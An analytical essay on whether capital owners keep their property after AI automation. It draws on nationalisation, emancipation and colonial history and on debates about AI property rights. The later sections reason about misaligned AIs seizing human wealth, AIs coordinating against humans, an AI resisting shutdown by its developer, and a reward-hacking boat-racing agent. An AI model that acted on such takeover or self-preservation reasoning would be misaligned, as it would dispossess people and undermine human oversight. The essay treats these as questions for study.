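### Oil nationalisations since 1960

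Oil is a good test of the theory because oil fields can't move and governments can hardly take over an oil company in secret. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied nationalisations worldwide between 1960 and 2006. Their VoxEU column on an earlier version of the paper counts 73 up to 2002, most of them in the 1970s, when oil was expensive. Nationalisations almost stopped when the price fell in the 1980s and 1990s, then returned with high prices in the 2000s.

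The three economists tested whether a country was more likely to nationalise when the oil price was above its long-run trend. They also used two ratings of each country's institutions, one for how democratic it was and one for how far other bodies could restrain its leader. High prices and weak institutions both made nationalisation more likely. The result for institutions held when the economists compared each country only with itself at other times, so it can't simply reflect lasting differences between countries, such as some having more oil.

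High oil prices can lead a government to seize a private oil company because nobody can force it to honour the alternative, an agreed tax that rises with the oil price and leaves the more efficient private company in charge. The government will keep to such an agreement only as long as good future relations are worth more to it than the company's profits today, and a price spike makes those profits more tempting.

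This supports the part of Vernon's theory about governments weighing a seizure against future investment. It is weaker evidence about skills, because the study tests prices and institutions rather than whether governments had learned to run the wells. Past seizures have led to losses of output and national income, so some governments clearly took over before they were ready.

Foreign armed forces had also protected the oil companies. After Iran nationalised the British company now called BP in 1951, Britain and the United States blocked Iran's oil exports and backed a coup in 1953. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026), in *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, find that American, British and French military interventions fell from about 2.4 a year to one after 1967. Expropriations across all industries then rose from around 15 a year to 40. The rise began several years before the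 oil price jumped in 1973, so high prices can't fully explain it.

Their model builds on Thomas and Worrall, in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*. A government leaves a company alone if

δV ≥ (1 − e)(R − T)

V is the value of everything the government expects to get from the company from next year onwards, and δ is how much the government values next year's money compared with this year's. R is the company's revenue this year, T is the tax it pays, and e is the chance that a court or a foreign navy stops the seizure. If revenue is 20 and tax is 10, an attempted seizure brings in 2 on average when e is 80%, and 10 when e is zero. Companies without outside protection therefore have an incentive to start small and promise the government more money later.

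Paltseva and her co-authors tested this with records of 7,450 oil and gas fields. In countries with weak institutions, American, British and French companies began to take two to four years longer to extract most of a field's output. Companies from other rich countries, which had never had the same military protection, had always been this slow. The host governments' share of the profits rose by about 20 percentage points. So the threat of seizure can cost owners a lot of money even if they never lose a field.

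Governments rarely seized firms outright, even during the wave of expropriations in the 1960s and 1970s. Kobrin found that they expropriated fewer than 5% of the foreign-owned firms in developing countries between 1960 and 1976.

### War Communism in Russia, 1918–1921

The Bolsheviks seized far more than an oil industry, without knowing how to run what they took. Their economic policy during the Russian Civil War is called War Communism. *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) reports that the new government nationalised the banks in January 1918, foreign trade in April and large-scale industry in June. By November 1920 public ownership extended to workshops with one or two workers.

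In some factories the workers had already expelled the owners and elected managers, but discipline and production collapsed. As the former owners and their agents fled, the government created a bureaucracy that gave each factory compulsory quotas.

Markevich and Harrison had earlier estimated Russia's output for these years in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (2011). The figures below all cover the territory within the Soviet Union's borders between the world wars.

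| Output as a percentage of 1913 | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 | 1921 | 1927/28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | 73% | 31% | 17% | 17% | 16% | 118% |
| Agriculture | 80% | 61% | 53% | 50% | 45% | 111% |
| National income | 82% | 50% | 43% | 42% | 38% | 110% |

War doesn't explain the timing of the decline very well. Half of the fall in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting, and the decline was concentrated in the sectors that the Bolsheviks nationalised early. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants cut the area they sowed by a fifth in provinces with fighting and by 12% in provinces without any.

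The collapse had other causes besides the seizure of property. The Bolsheviks inherited high inflation and a failing food supply. In 1918 they lost Ukraine, which had grown two-fifths of the grain, and their brigades took grain from peasants by force. Nobody can say confidently how much of the collapse came from driving out the factory owners.

The seized wealth did little to fill the state's budget, yet the government kept extending nationalisation for more than two years. Being useful to the state gives owners little protection against a government that opposes private ownership on principle or is fighting to survive.

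The Bolsheviks found that they still needed some of the people they had driven out. In 1918 Lenin defended paying high salaries to engineers and managers from the old regime because the Bolsheviks needed their skills to run the factories, but he had no such need for the shareholders. From 1921 the government allowed private trade again and leased out some small factories, but it kept the large ones. The output of large-scale industry passed its 1913 level in 1926/27 without the former owners. A government with AI that could do the engineers' and managers' work might avoid much of the slump that Russia went through between those years.

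### What emancipation cost slaveholders

The abolition of slavery in the United States cancelled property claims worth more than half a year's national output, according to *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019). The government compensated slaveholders only in Washington, D.C., and gave no general compensation to formerly enslaved people.

Between 1860 and 1870, wealth fell by 38% for the median white Southern household and by 75% for a household at the 90th percentile. Falling land prices and the war itself caused some of this loss. To isolate the effect of emancipation, the three economists used census records to compare households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. They found that households with more of their wealth in slaves lost more.

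By 1900, however, their sons had caught up with the sons of the comparison families. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), the published version of the study, describes the sons' recovery as almost complete and the grandsons' as complete by 1940. The best evidence points to connections as the explanation, because sons of slaveholders often married into former slaveholding families that had lost less than their own. Money can't explain the recovery, because the families had lost it. Skill at running plantations doesn't seem to explain it either, since sons also recovered in towns and in areas that didn't specialise in cotton.

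"Recovered" here means relative to other white Southerners. By 1870, even Southerners who had probably owned no slaves had at least 50% less wealth than Northerners who had been equally rich before the war. About a quarter of the South's losses relative to the North remained among the sons in 1900.

Slaveholding families also kept assets that Russian factory owners didn't. By 1866 the chance of land reform had passed, and most Southerners kept their land. The old elite regained enough political influence to pass laws that restricted freed people's movement and kept labour cheap. By 1940 the grandsons often had white-collar jobs, but under full automation a family that had lost its capital could not recover through such jobs.

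Slaveholders had almost no warning of emancipation from asset prices. The price of slaves more than doubled during the 1850s and peaked in the summer of 1860, less than a year before the Civil War. Moderate abolitionists had repeatedly proposed paying owners to free the people they held, but slaveholders rejected the idea, perhaps hoping for a better offer, and nearly all of them ended up receiving no compensation.

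### If voters keep power

Mowshowitz expects that if voters still control the government in a world of extreme inequality, they will redistribute wealth on a massive scale and confiscate some very large fortunes. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier in some ways, because governments would no longer need to let people keep a large share of their earnings to encourage hard work, and because many people regard income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages.

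How much owners would lose depends on whether voters want everyone to live comfortably or want equality. If supporting everyone without capital would take 20% of today's output, the same support would take only 0.2% after output grew 100-fold, a tax that owners would barely notice.

Limiting inequality would take a much higher tax. If the rich earn a 50% annual return on their wealth and save all of it while the economy grows by 40%, their share of wealth keeps rising. An annual wealth tax of about 7% would stop the rise, because 1.5 × 0.93 is roughly 1.4. The owners would still get about 40% richer every year, but they would no longer pull ahead of everyone else. A higher rate would shrink their share.

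Trammell and Patel favour a global, progressive tax on capital because it would spread ownership as well as income. A flat tax on consumption would harm growth less, but they think it would still allow ownership to become completely concentrated. They admit that taxing capital would harm growth more in an automated economy than it does today, because saving would drive growth.

They see heavy taxes on large inheritances as especially promising. Around half of the money people leave behind is left only because they died before spending it, so taxing it does less to discourage saving. Mowshowitz objects that the very rich might not die in a world with such advanced technology. Taxing land and other natural resources wouldn't slow growth, but their owners receive too little of the world's income for such a tax to contain inequality.

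### If governments stop needing their citizens

These taxes depend on voters still being able to make governments act. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that voters could lose this power once AI replaces workers. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. A ruler who lives off oil exports doesn't need educated workers or willing taxpayers, so he can neglect schools and ignore complaints. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies everywhere a similar source of income, which would leave them with less reason to invest in people.

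The resource curse isn't inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has used the money for public services. Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that developed countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. But the elderly can vote and most have relatives who work, and nobody has seen whether such support would last if almost everyone needed it.

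Trammell and Patel think people could keep real power without being useful workers, because power can also come from being able to destroy things. They hope societies could deliberately preserve enough of people's power to give everyone a say, and compare this to going to the gym after machines have taken over physical work.

Capital owners are safe from the intelligence curse only while they have something that a government that gets its revenue from AI needs and can't replace. Once the government can run the data centres and robot factories itself, it no longer needs an owner outside the ruling group, just as it doesn't need a mine owner whose staff AI has replaced.

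The record of oil states is discouraging for capital owners. Iraq, Libya and Venezuela all took over their oil industries during the 1970s, and Guriev and his co-authors found that weak institutions made such seizures more likely. Their evidence concerns foreign companies, which cannot vote in the host country, but rulers have treated rich citizens similarly. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man when police arrested him in 2003, after he funded opposition parties. The government broke up his oil company, Yukos, over enormous tax claims, and most of it went to the state company Rosneft. Russian tycoons who stayed out of politics mostly kept their businesses. In 2017 the Saudi authorities detained hundreds of princes and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh, and said they had recovered more than $100 billion in settlements.

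A ruler who didn't need taxpayers might still let some rich people keep their property, out of friendship or habit, but only for as long as he liked. Courts and elections that restrain a government also protect owners, even when voters choose to raise taxes. An owner without political power might therefore be safer under a democracy that took half their income than under a dictator who, for now, took nothing.

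### How much control would citizens get?

If governments redistribute, they could leave capital with its current owners or transfer it to others. Trammell and Ho sort the main proposals by how much control each gives ordinary people over capital.

| Scheme | Who owns the capital | What ordinary people control |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners, who give some income away | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | Private owners, who pay taxes | Their votes for the government that taxes and regulates firms |
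| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, as a shareholder | Their votes for the government that manages the shares |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, who each receive shares | Their dividends, and their votes as shareholders if the shares carry them |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Citizens, who each receive particular machines or buildings | The power to redirect, stop or even destroy their machines |

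The kill switches would restore something like the power to strike, because people could switch off their machines as workers once withdrew their labour. The idea is partly a thought experiment, and Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the switches could be very dangerous.

The ranking isn't exact. A democratic state with a large block of shares might influence a company more than millions of small shareholders could. People could also buy shares with a basic income. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might hand out capital rather than income: some people would save too little, widespread ownership protects everyone from a few people becoming too powerful, and large funds can invest more cheaply.

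Current owners would keep ownership of their capital under a basic income, although the tax to fund it could take much of their return. The other public schemes would require someone to give up capital or issue new shares. If the state bought shares at the market price with money from a tax on everyone, existing owners would exchange shares for cash. If it demanded new shares without paying for them, it would dilute existing owners' stakes.

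Sweden came fairly close to transferring ownership of its large companies from shareholders to workers. In the 1970s the trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that these companies should issue new shares worth 20% of their profits every year to funds controlled by workers. At a 10% return on capital, the funds would receive shares worth 2% of each company's value a year and own half of it after 35 years. Swedish business fought the plan, and parliament passed only a weak version in 1983, which a later government abolished. Full automation might bring returns of 50%, at which the original plan would give the funds half of each company in about seven years.

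### Can owners move their capital out of reach?

Owners can respond to heavy taxes by investing elsewhere. When Canada introduced its National Energy Program in the 1980s, oil companies moved their rigs abroad, cancelled investments and enlisted the American government's help. According to a study cited by Eden et al., these tactics defeated the programme.

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital flight easier. Robot factories could go to places with few or no skilled workers, and perhaps eventually to the open ocean or outer space. Owners could also move their capital quickly without shipping machines, by putting all new investment in another country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes around a decade for the other country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the one that raised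 taxes. If capital earns 100% a year, it takes less than a year.

Governments now have some power over tax havens because a small population can't do much without trading with other countries. But with enough robots, such a country could outgrow its neighbours and might even threaten them. This is why Trammell and Patel want a global tax and aren't confident that governments will agree on one.

Mowshowitz is less worried, at least as long as the capital stays on Earth. Powerful countries can restrict the movement of money and force weaker ones to cooperate, if their leaders want to. Factories also need land, energy and chips, wherever the owner lives.

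Owners who fled would face Vernon's problem again. A haven would offer excellent terms until the factories were built, and could then raise taxes or seize the factories. The owners might be able to defend themselves by keeping new investment elsewhere, or by controlling software that the factories couldn't run without. But a small haven might not be able to protect them from a larger country that wanted the factories too.

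A sovereign wealth fund partly protects a government from losing revenue when companies move abroad, because shareholders receive dividends wherever a company is based. A government that wants a lasting share of AI profits may therefore prefer to own shares in AI companies rather than tax them.

### Recent votes and state stakes

Recent proposals to tax large fortunes failed in France and Switzerland. On 31 October 2025 the French National Assembly voted 228 to 172 against a minimum tax of 2% a year on fortunes above €100 million. A month later, 78% of Swiss voters rejected a 50% tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs, after opponents warned that rich people would leave. These votes suggest that fear of capital flight already persuades people. They are weaker evidence about what voters would do under full automation, because most voters still lived on wages or on pensions earned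 by working.

Governments have been more willing to take a direct role in chip companies. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which came from grants it had already awarded to the company. The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, so existing shareholders gave up part of their company at a discount. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. On Trammell and Ho's scale, this is a small step towards a sovereign wealth fund, but it gives the public very little control.

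In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. A court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. Wingtech still owned the company but no longer controlled it. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers around the world began to run short. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, but the court's measures stayed in place. Wingtech kept some leverage because Nexperia depended on a factory that the Dutch government couldn't take over.

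## Whether AI systems would respect human property

Wingtech lost control of Nexperia because Dutch judges and officials had the power to decide who could vote its shares. Jan Kulveit made the more general point in February 2026 that a property right is, in practice, often an entry in a database that a state or company runs, backed by the state's power to enforce it. People still do most of the enforcement. If AI systems did it instead, they could dispossess an owner by no longer enforcing the claim.

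Eliezer Yudkowsky sees no reason to assume that superintelligent AI would care about human property titles. He compares claiming ownership to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks it unwise to expect today's property claims to last indefinitely once such AI exists.

The worry that AI systems would not respect human property is mainly about misaligned AI. If every AI system did what its owner wanted, human property would depend on which people controlled those systems. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example of an AI acquiring a goal that nobody chose. Researchers trained an AI to race a boat in a video game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. That behaviour was harmless, but a more capable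 AI with an unwanted goal might have a use for the land, power stations and chips that people own.

### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that even misaligned AIs would usually have good reason to leave human property alone, as long as they owned property themselves. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war if Alaska resisted. Assadi thinks they leave Alaskans alone partly because they care about them, but mainly because seizing Alaskans' property would make everyone else fear losing their own. People who expect to lose what they build stop working and investing, so even those who gained from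 the seizure would have less to buy. He cites the collapse of Russian output under War Communism as evidence.

On this view, property is a convention, like driving on one side of the road. Drivers keep to their side because leaving it would endanger them too, even if they don't care about one another. Respect for property doesn't seem to be an instinct. Assadi points to hunter-gatherer bands that expected skilled hunters to share their kills, and ridiculed, expelled or even murdered those who refused. So AIs wouldn't need human feelings to respect property. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, which might get it more of them than a risky war would.

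In his AXRP interview, Assadi imagines three groups of AIs with different abilities. If the strongest took everything from humans, the weakest group would expect the same treatment once it became obsolete. It might refuse to work for the same wages, or destroy its own data centre before anyone could seize it. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that the AIs could easily distinguish those who do useful work from those who do none. Assadi replies that AIs that are useful now may not be later, and would still want to keep their savings then.

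Filan also points out that a strong AI could run more copies of itself on a weaker AI's computers, which makes conquest more tempting for AIs than for people. He worries that one seizure could set off others. If each of 100 AIs independently had a 0.5% chance of starting one, a figure he suggests for the sake of argument, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of them would do so. Assadi agrees that this is concerning but says AIs might police one another to protect the system.

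### When would seizure pay?

How much protection this fear gives depends on how much humans own. Suppose humans hold a share h of the world's wealth and AIs hold the rest, 1 − h. If the AIs take everything from humans, they gain h. But there is a chance q that the seizure destroys the convention and the takers lose their own wealth too. On average, seizure pays when

h > q(1 − h), or h/(1 − h) > q

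| Chance that the takers lose their own wealth (q) | Seizure pays if humans hold more than |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 50% |

The last row is a problem for Assadi's argument. If humans own more than half of all wealth, AIs that care only about average gains would be better off seizing it, even if they were certain to lose everything they already owned. Humans own almost everything today, so at first they would have to rely on AIs being unable or unwilling to take it.

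AIs' fear that their own property would be seized next protects human property better as the human share of wealth shrinks. If half of the growth on humans' wealth leaked to AIs, and the AIs kept all the growth on theirs, the human share would fall to about 3% after 1,000-fold growth, which is below the 4.8% threshold. Human property would therefore be most at risk while AIs were strong enough to seize it and humans still owned enough to make seizing it worthwhile.

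The condition leaves out several things that would make seizure less attractive. Humans might win, or destroy much of what they owned while losing. If the AIs had a 90% chance of success and the fighting destroyed half of the property, the threshold at q = 5% would rise from 4.8% to 10%. Cautious AIs would also need more to gain. If they valued each doubling of their wealth equally, and failure left them with 1% of what they had, the threshold would be about 22%. Some AIs might also like people or object to theft.

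Other omitted possibilities make seizure more attractive. The AIs might take half of human wealth instead of all of it, and frighten fewer bystanders. They might also take it only once, under a rule that clearly couldn't apply to any AI, which would make q very small. Nobody knows what q would be, and the 5% is made up. Most of the disagreement between Assadi and his critics is about the size of q.

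### Could AIs agree on a different rule?

AIs might abandon the existing property convention if they could easily replace it with one that left humans out. Assadi considers three replacements: one AI owns everything, only the AIs that are best at coordinating own property, or all AIs own property and humans don't.

A single dominant AI could take everything because nobody could stop it. The usual scenario for how such an AI would arise is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. Whether this happens depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the AI workforce four times as productive. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the workforce does it four times as fast, so it takes half as long. If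 r is 0.5, the workforce becomes only 1.4 times as productive, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has been above one in recent AI research, though the estimates are very noisy. But recent progress has also relied on more chips and data. A software intelligence explosion would happen too fast for anybody to build many new chips, and the AIs would have to generate their own data, which works for chess but not for geography. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5–10%.

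If there is no explosion, he expects AIs to join the economy gradually, because they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. One of his examples, from around the start of 2026, was that AIs struggled to book flights. They have improved quickly since, but the argument requires only that they depend on people for something while they become part of the legal system.

Even if AI progresses slowly, there may not be many independent AIs. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of copies of one system could count as a single decision-maker if they had the same goals and could coordinate. The first company to build AI with human-level abilities might also discourage investment in rivals, which could leave one AI dominant.

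AIs that coordinate perfectly could also do without property rights, which exist largely to solve coordination problems. Assadi doubts that AIs could coordinate perfectly, because even rational parties fail to reach agreements when they can't prove what they know or commit to keeping a promise. AIs could show one another their code, but neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs themselves. They could jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one party might hide a back door in it.

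Assadi thinks people would still be safe if some AIs were merely much better coordinators than humans. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't take his cart. Humans don't trade with ants, but that is because ants can't understand an offer. But the Amazon comparison is too comforting, because the ice cream seller is protected by police and courts that Amazon doesn't control, and he has the same vote as its chief executive. Amazon's restraint would be stronger evidence if it commanded the police.

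Mowshowitz considers it likely that AIs would protect one another's property but not humans'. He expects AIs to coordinate against human owners if humans don't lose their wealth fast enough by other means, and says others have often done this to groups that had wealth but little power. Assadi replies that most natural ways of dividing the world into groups don't lead to war between them, and that AIs and humans would probably belong to mixed coalitions. An AI that works with a human-owned company might have more in common with that company than with a rival's AI.

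Many societies have protected property well while denying property rights to one group. The American South had courts, mortgages and secure titles for white people, and treated millions of black people as property. White owners had little reason to fear enslavement, because the law drew the line by race. A line between humans and AIs would be at least as clear, so AI systems could deny property rights to humans without making their own less secure.

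People are more likely to fear that their own property will be seized next when their money depends on the victims. When the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants with Jewish ancestry, the merchants' creditors often couldn't recover their loans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese at all. By contrast, when Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290 and took their houses and the debts owed to them, Parliament granted him a large tax. Human owners would probably be safer if AIs lent to them, borrowed from them and held shares in the same companies, because an attack on humans would then also cost many AIs money.

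### What happened to property under colonial rule

Colonial history is the closest precedent for owners facing a far stronger society. Assadi argues that conquerors rarely took everything, and that when they did, it was often a mistake.

British India is his strongest example. Princes still ruled about two-fifths of the territory in the early twentieth century, and some kept their lands until after independence. In 1793 the East India Company gave Bengal's landlords permanent property rights, but it demanded about nine-tenths of their rents in tax and auctioned the estates of those who couldn't pay. In the 1840s and 1850s it annexed several princely states, which helped provoke the rebellion of 1857. Queen Victoria then promised to respect the remaining princes' rights, and the annexations largely stopped. This supports the idea that seizing one owner's property frightens the others.

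The British also needed the people they had conquered. Princes and landlords kept order cheaply, and peasants paid the taxes. AXRP tells a similar story about the Mongols, who reportedly considered killing the Chinese and turning their fields into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. Under full automation, human owners would have land and shares but no labour worth taxing, so AI systems would not have this reason to spare them.

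Dispossession went much further where settlers wanted land and had little use for the people living on it. Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which total expropriation was rational. He attributes it to an enormous gap in technology and to the lack of any Tasmanian authorities the British could negotiate with. He expects AIs and humans to avoid this because they will have shared a legal system from the start.

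Historians' accounts make the dispossession of Aboriginal Tasmanians seem less inevitable. In the 1820s colonists spread across Tasmania's grasslands with their sheep, and Aboriginal people fought back, killing more than 200 colonists. The Aboriginal population fell from thousands to a few hundred. At the end of 1831 the government's envoy, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded two of the war leaders, Tongerlongeter and Montpelliatta, to stop fighting, and they went to Hobart to meet the governor. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they believed they had made an agreement with him. The government sent the survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died, many from disease. Their descendants still live in Tasmania.

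The British could negotiate with the Tasmanians, but the Tasmanians had no way to enforce an agreement. Human owners could face the same problem even if AIs understood them perfectly. The settlers' own land grants remained secure, which suggests that the settlers didn't see taking Tasmanian land as a threat to property in general.

The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi, because they had adopted much of the American legal system. By the late 1820s they had farms, a newspaper and a written constitution, and some owned slaves. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia gave the land away in a lottery anyway. A small Cherokee faction signed a removal treaty in 1835, and soldiers forced most of the nation west in 1838. The usual estimate is that roughly 4,000 people died.

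Assadi blames the removal of the Cherokee on Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He contrasts this with Thomas Jefferson's policy, which encouraged the Cherokee to farm more intensively so that they would need less land and could give up the rest. He thinks removal was irrational even for the United States, because other nations learned not to trust its promises. Some evidence supports this view. The House of Representatives passed Jackson's removal bill by only 102 votes to 97, and the Seminole, who also faced removal, fought a seven-year war that cost tens of millions of dollars.

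But the contrast between the two presidents is weaker than he suggests. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would end Native claims to land in the state. Removal also made many people rich. In *Unworthy Republic* (2020), the historian Claudio Saunt describes how planters wanted the land for cotton and northern financiers profited from speculating in it. A policy can be costly for a country and still enrich the people who push for it. Some AIs could likewise gain from taking human property, even if most of them would be better off leaving humans alone.

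### Would AIs without rights revolt?

Assadi thinks denying property to AIs would make conflict between AIs and humans more likely, because all AIs would then share a grievance. He compares this to slavery, writing that rebels in the war led by Spartacus crucified Roman captives and that in 1804 Haiti's ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French people still there.

The ancient evidence about Spartacus is thin. The historian Appian, writing about two centuries later, says Spartacus crucified one Roman prisoner and killed 300 others. In Haiti, the massacre came after independence rather than during the first uprising. France had abolished slavery in 1794, but in 1802 Napoleon sent an army to regain control of the colony, and people there learned that he was restoring slavery elsewhere. Dessalines's forces killed several thousand people but spared some groups, including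 Polish soldiers who had changed sides.

Haiti also had property rights that excluded one group. Its 1805 constitution declared property sacred, but it also confiscated everything that had belonged to white French people and barred most white people from owning land. The new owners evidently didn't think that taking French plantations put their own at risk. The danger came from France, which sent warships in 1825 and made Haiti promise 150 million francs in compensation for the former colonists.

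Other revolts were less indiscriminate. Tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica revolted at the end of 1831. They burned many estates but killed only about 14 white people, while the authorities killed more than 500 of the rebels. The revolt strengthened the case for abolition in Britain, and Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery and pay slaveholders £20 million in compensation.

The danger of a revolt doesn't always persuade owners to grant rights. After Nat Turner's rebellion killed about 55 white people in Virginia in 1831, the state's legislature debated ending slavery. Assadi recalls on AXRP that one speaker compared slaveholding to farming tigers, because the owner kept the profits while the neighbours shared the risk. The legislature kept slavery and tightened the restrictions on black people. AI companies would have a similar incentive to keep the profits from unpaid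 AI labour while everyone shared the risk of a revolt.

The comparison with enslaved people is limited because they wanted freedom before anyone enslaved them, while an AI's goals come largely from its training. AIs without property would revolt only if they wanted something their owners wouldn't give them.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to own property, but their argument depends on trade between AIs and humans. They start from today's law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company will want to shut it down. The AI can pursue its own goals only if it survives, so it has a reason to resist, and to attack anyone who might help the company. The preprint of their article represents this with made-up payoffs:

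| | AIs attack | AIs don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans don't attack | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000.

A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other wouldn't help, because no court would survive an attack to enforce it. Giving AIs a right not to be shut down wouldn't help much either, because humans would lose whatever the AIs gained, and humans couldn't credibly promise to honour the right as AIs became more powerful. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as an exchange of computing time for a vaccine design. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000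 it would gain from a successful surprise attack. For this to work, AIs need the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them.

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, people's usual tendency to value future gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But more exchanges aren't always enough, because distant ones eventually add almost nothing. If each side values each exchange at least 0.06% less than the one before, no number of exchanges will be worth 5,000. With one exchange a day, that happens at a discount rate of about 24% a year, well below the 50% returns that full automation might bring. More frequent or more valuable trade would solve the problem, so the peace depends on how much the two sides have to offer each other.

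Peace also depends on trust. Even with trade, attacking is the best response to a side that is about to attack. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001, each side needs to be about 99.9% sure that the other will not attack before staying peaceful is worth the risk. If trade is worth 10,000, being 17% sure is enough.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if humans have nothing left to trade. They think comparative advantage might lead AIs to keep paying people to maintain servers for a long time if chips were the scarce resource, because people don't need AI chips to live. But people do need energy, so if energy were scarce, the AIs would do better to take the power supply and let people starve. Their argument is therefore strongest for the years before full automation, while Assadi's is meant to work even when humans live entirely off their investments.

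Patel makes a more political argument in "Give AIs a stake in the future". At first, he argues, humans will own the computers, factories and power contracts, and still do much of the physical work. A group of AIs could try to build its own economy in a desert, but they would grow faster by renting what humans already had, as long as human laws weren't too burdensome. If Peru wants a lasting deal with China, he writes, it looks for terms that both sides have reasons to keep, rather than trying to make every Chinese leader love Peru.

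Patel compares AIs to American workers who support pensioners. Somebody with a six-figure salary might give up about a fifth of it to old people they have never met, because paying is easier than emigrating or becoming an outlaw. But they might leave if the tax were 99%. He thinks AIs would tolerate taxes for the same reason, provided people also honoured contracts with them and didn't mistreat them.

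One reader replied that groups which lose all their economic power rarely keep their political power, citing the European aristocracy. Most workers also have a reason to defend pensions, because they expect to become pensioners. AIs will never become human, so they would have less reason to defend human property. The leverage Patel describes is real but would shrink as AIs acquired their own factories and power stations.

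### What human owners would keep

Giving AIs property rights would itself take property from some capital owners. Assadi says on AXRP that humans would no longer own AIs, although they could own land, AI companies and the firms that supply them. Suppose AI labour accounts for 80% of the value of someone's $1 million stake in an AI company. If the law let AIs keep 90% of their earnings, the stake would fall to about $280,000. As with emancipation, the owners of the workers would bear the loss, and they would probably fight the change.

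Assadi expects companies to respond by training AIs that willingly hand over their wages, which would give the companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. Filan objects that a company able to do this could train its AIs to respect humans anyway, so property rights would add little. Assadi answers that the first AIs may be easy to align while their successors drift from human values, and property rights would matter then. In the interview, he puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction at roughly 5–10% if AIs get these rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

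Humans as a whole might still gain if free AIs made the economy grow faster. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that AIs would work harder and invent more if they could keep some of the proceeds. It cites a study finding that the abolition of Russian serfdom raised industrial output by 39% to 86%. If AIs consumed half of everything, humans would break even once the economy was twice as large as it would otherwise have been. With growth of 50% a year instead of 40%, that would take about ten years. But serfs had goals that didn't come from their lords, whereas training could make an AI want to do its job. Such an AI might work just as hard without pay.

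Even if AIs never stole anything, humans would probably end up with a small share of the world's wealth. Mowshowitz argues that AIs with property would come to own nearly all capital because they would be the best investors. Assadi agrees on AXRP that AIs will control most property in the future, and thinks people can do almost nothing to change this. He is less troubled, because a human with a tiny share of an enormous economy could still be very rich. His proposal is therefore a way for owners to keep their income and their lives, but not their economic position.

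Windfall Trust suggests taxing rich AIs and redistributing the money. This requires a government that still sides with humans when AIs hold most of the wealth. If AIs influenced the tax laws, they could use those laws against human owners. Suppose a human earns 2% of a piece of land's value from it each year, and an AI could earn 10%. A 3% annual tax on the land's value would be the same for either owner, but the human would have to find money elsewhere or sell, and the AI could easily afford to buy.

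Native Americans lost much of their land under laws that gave them individual titles. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided many reservations into family plots and let the government sell much of the remaining land to settlers. Many families later lost their plots through unpaid taxes, fraud or sales they had little choice about. Native-owned land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

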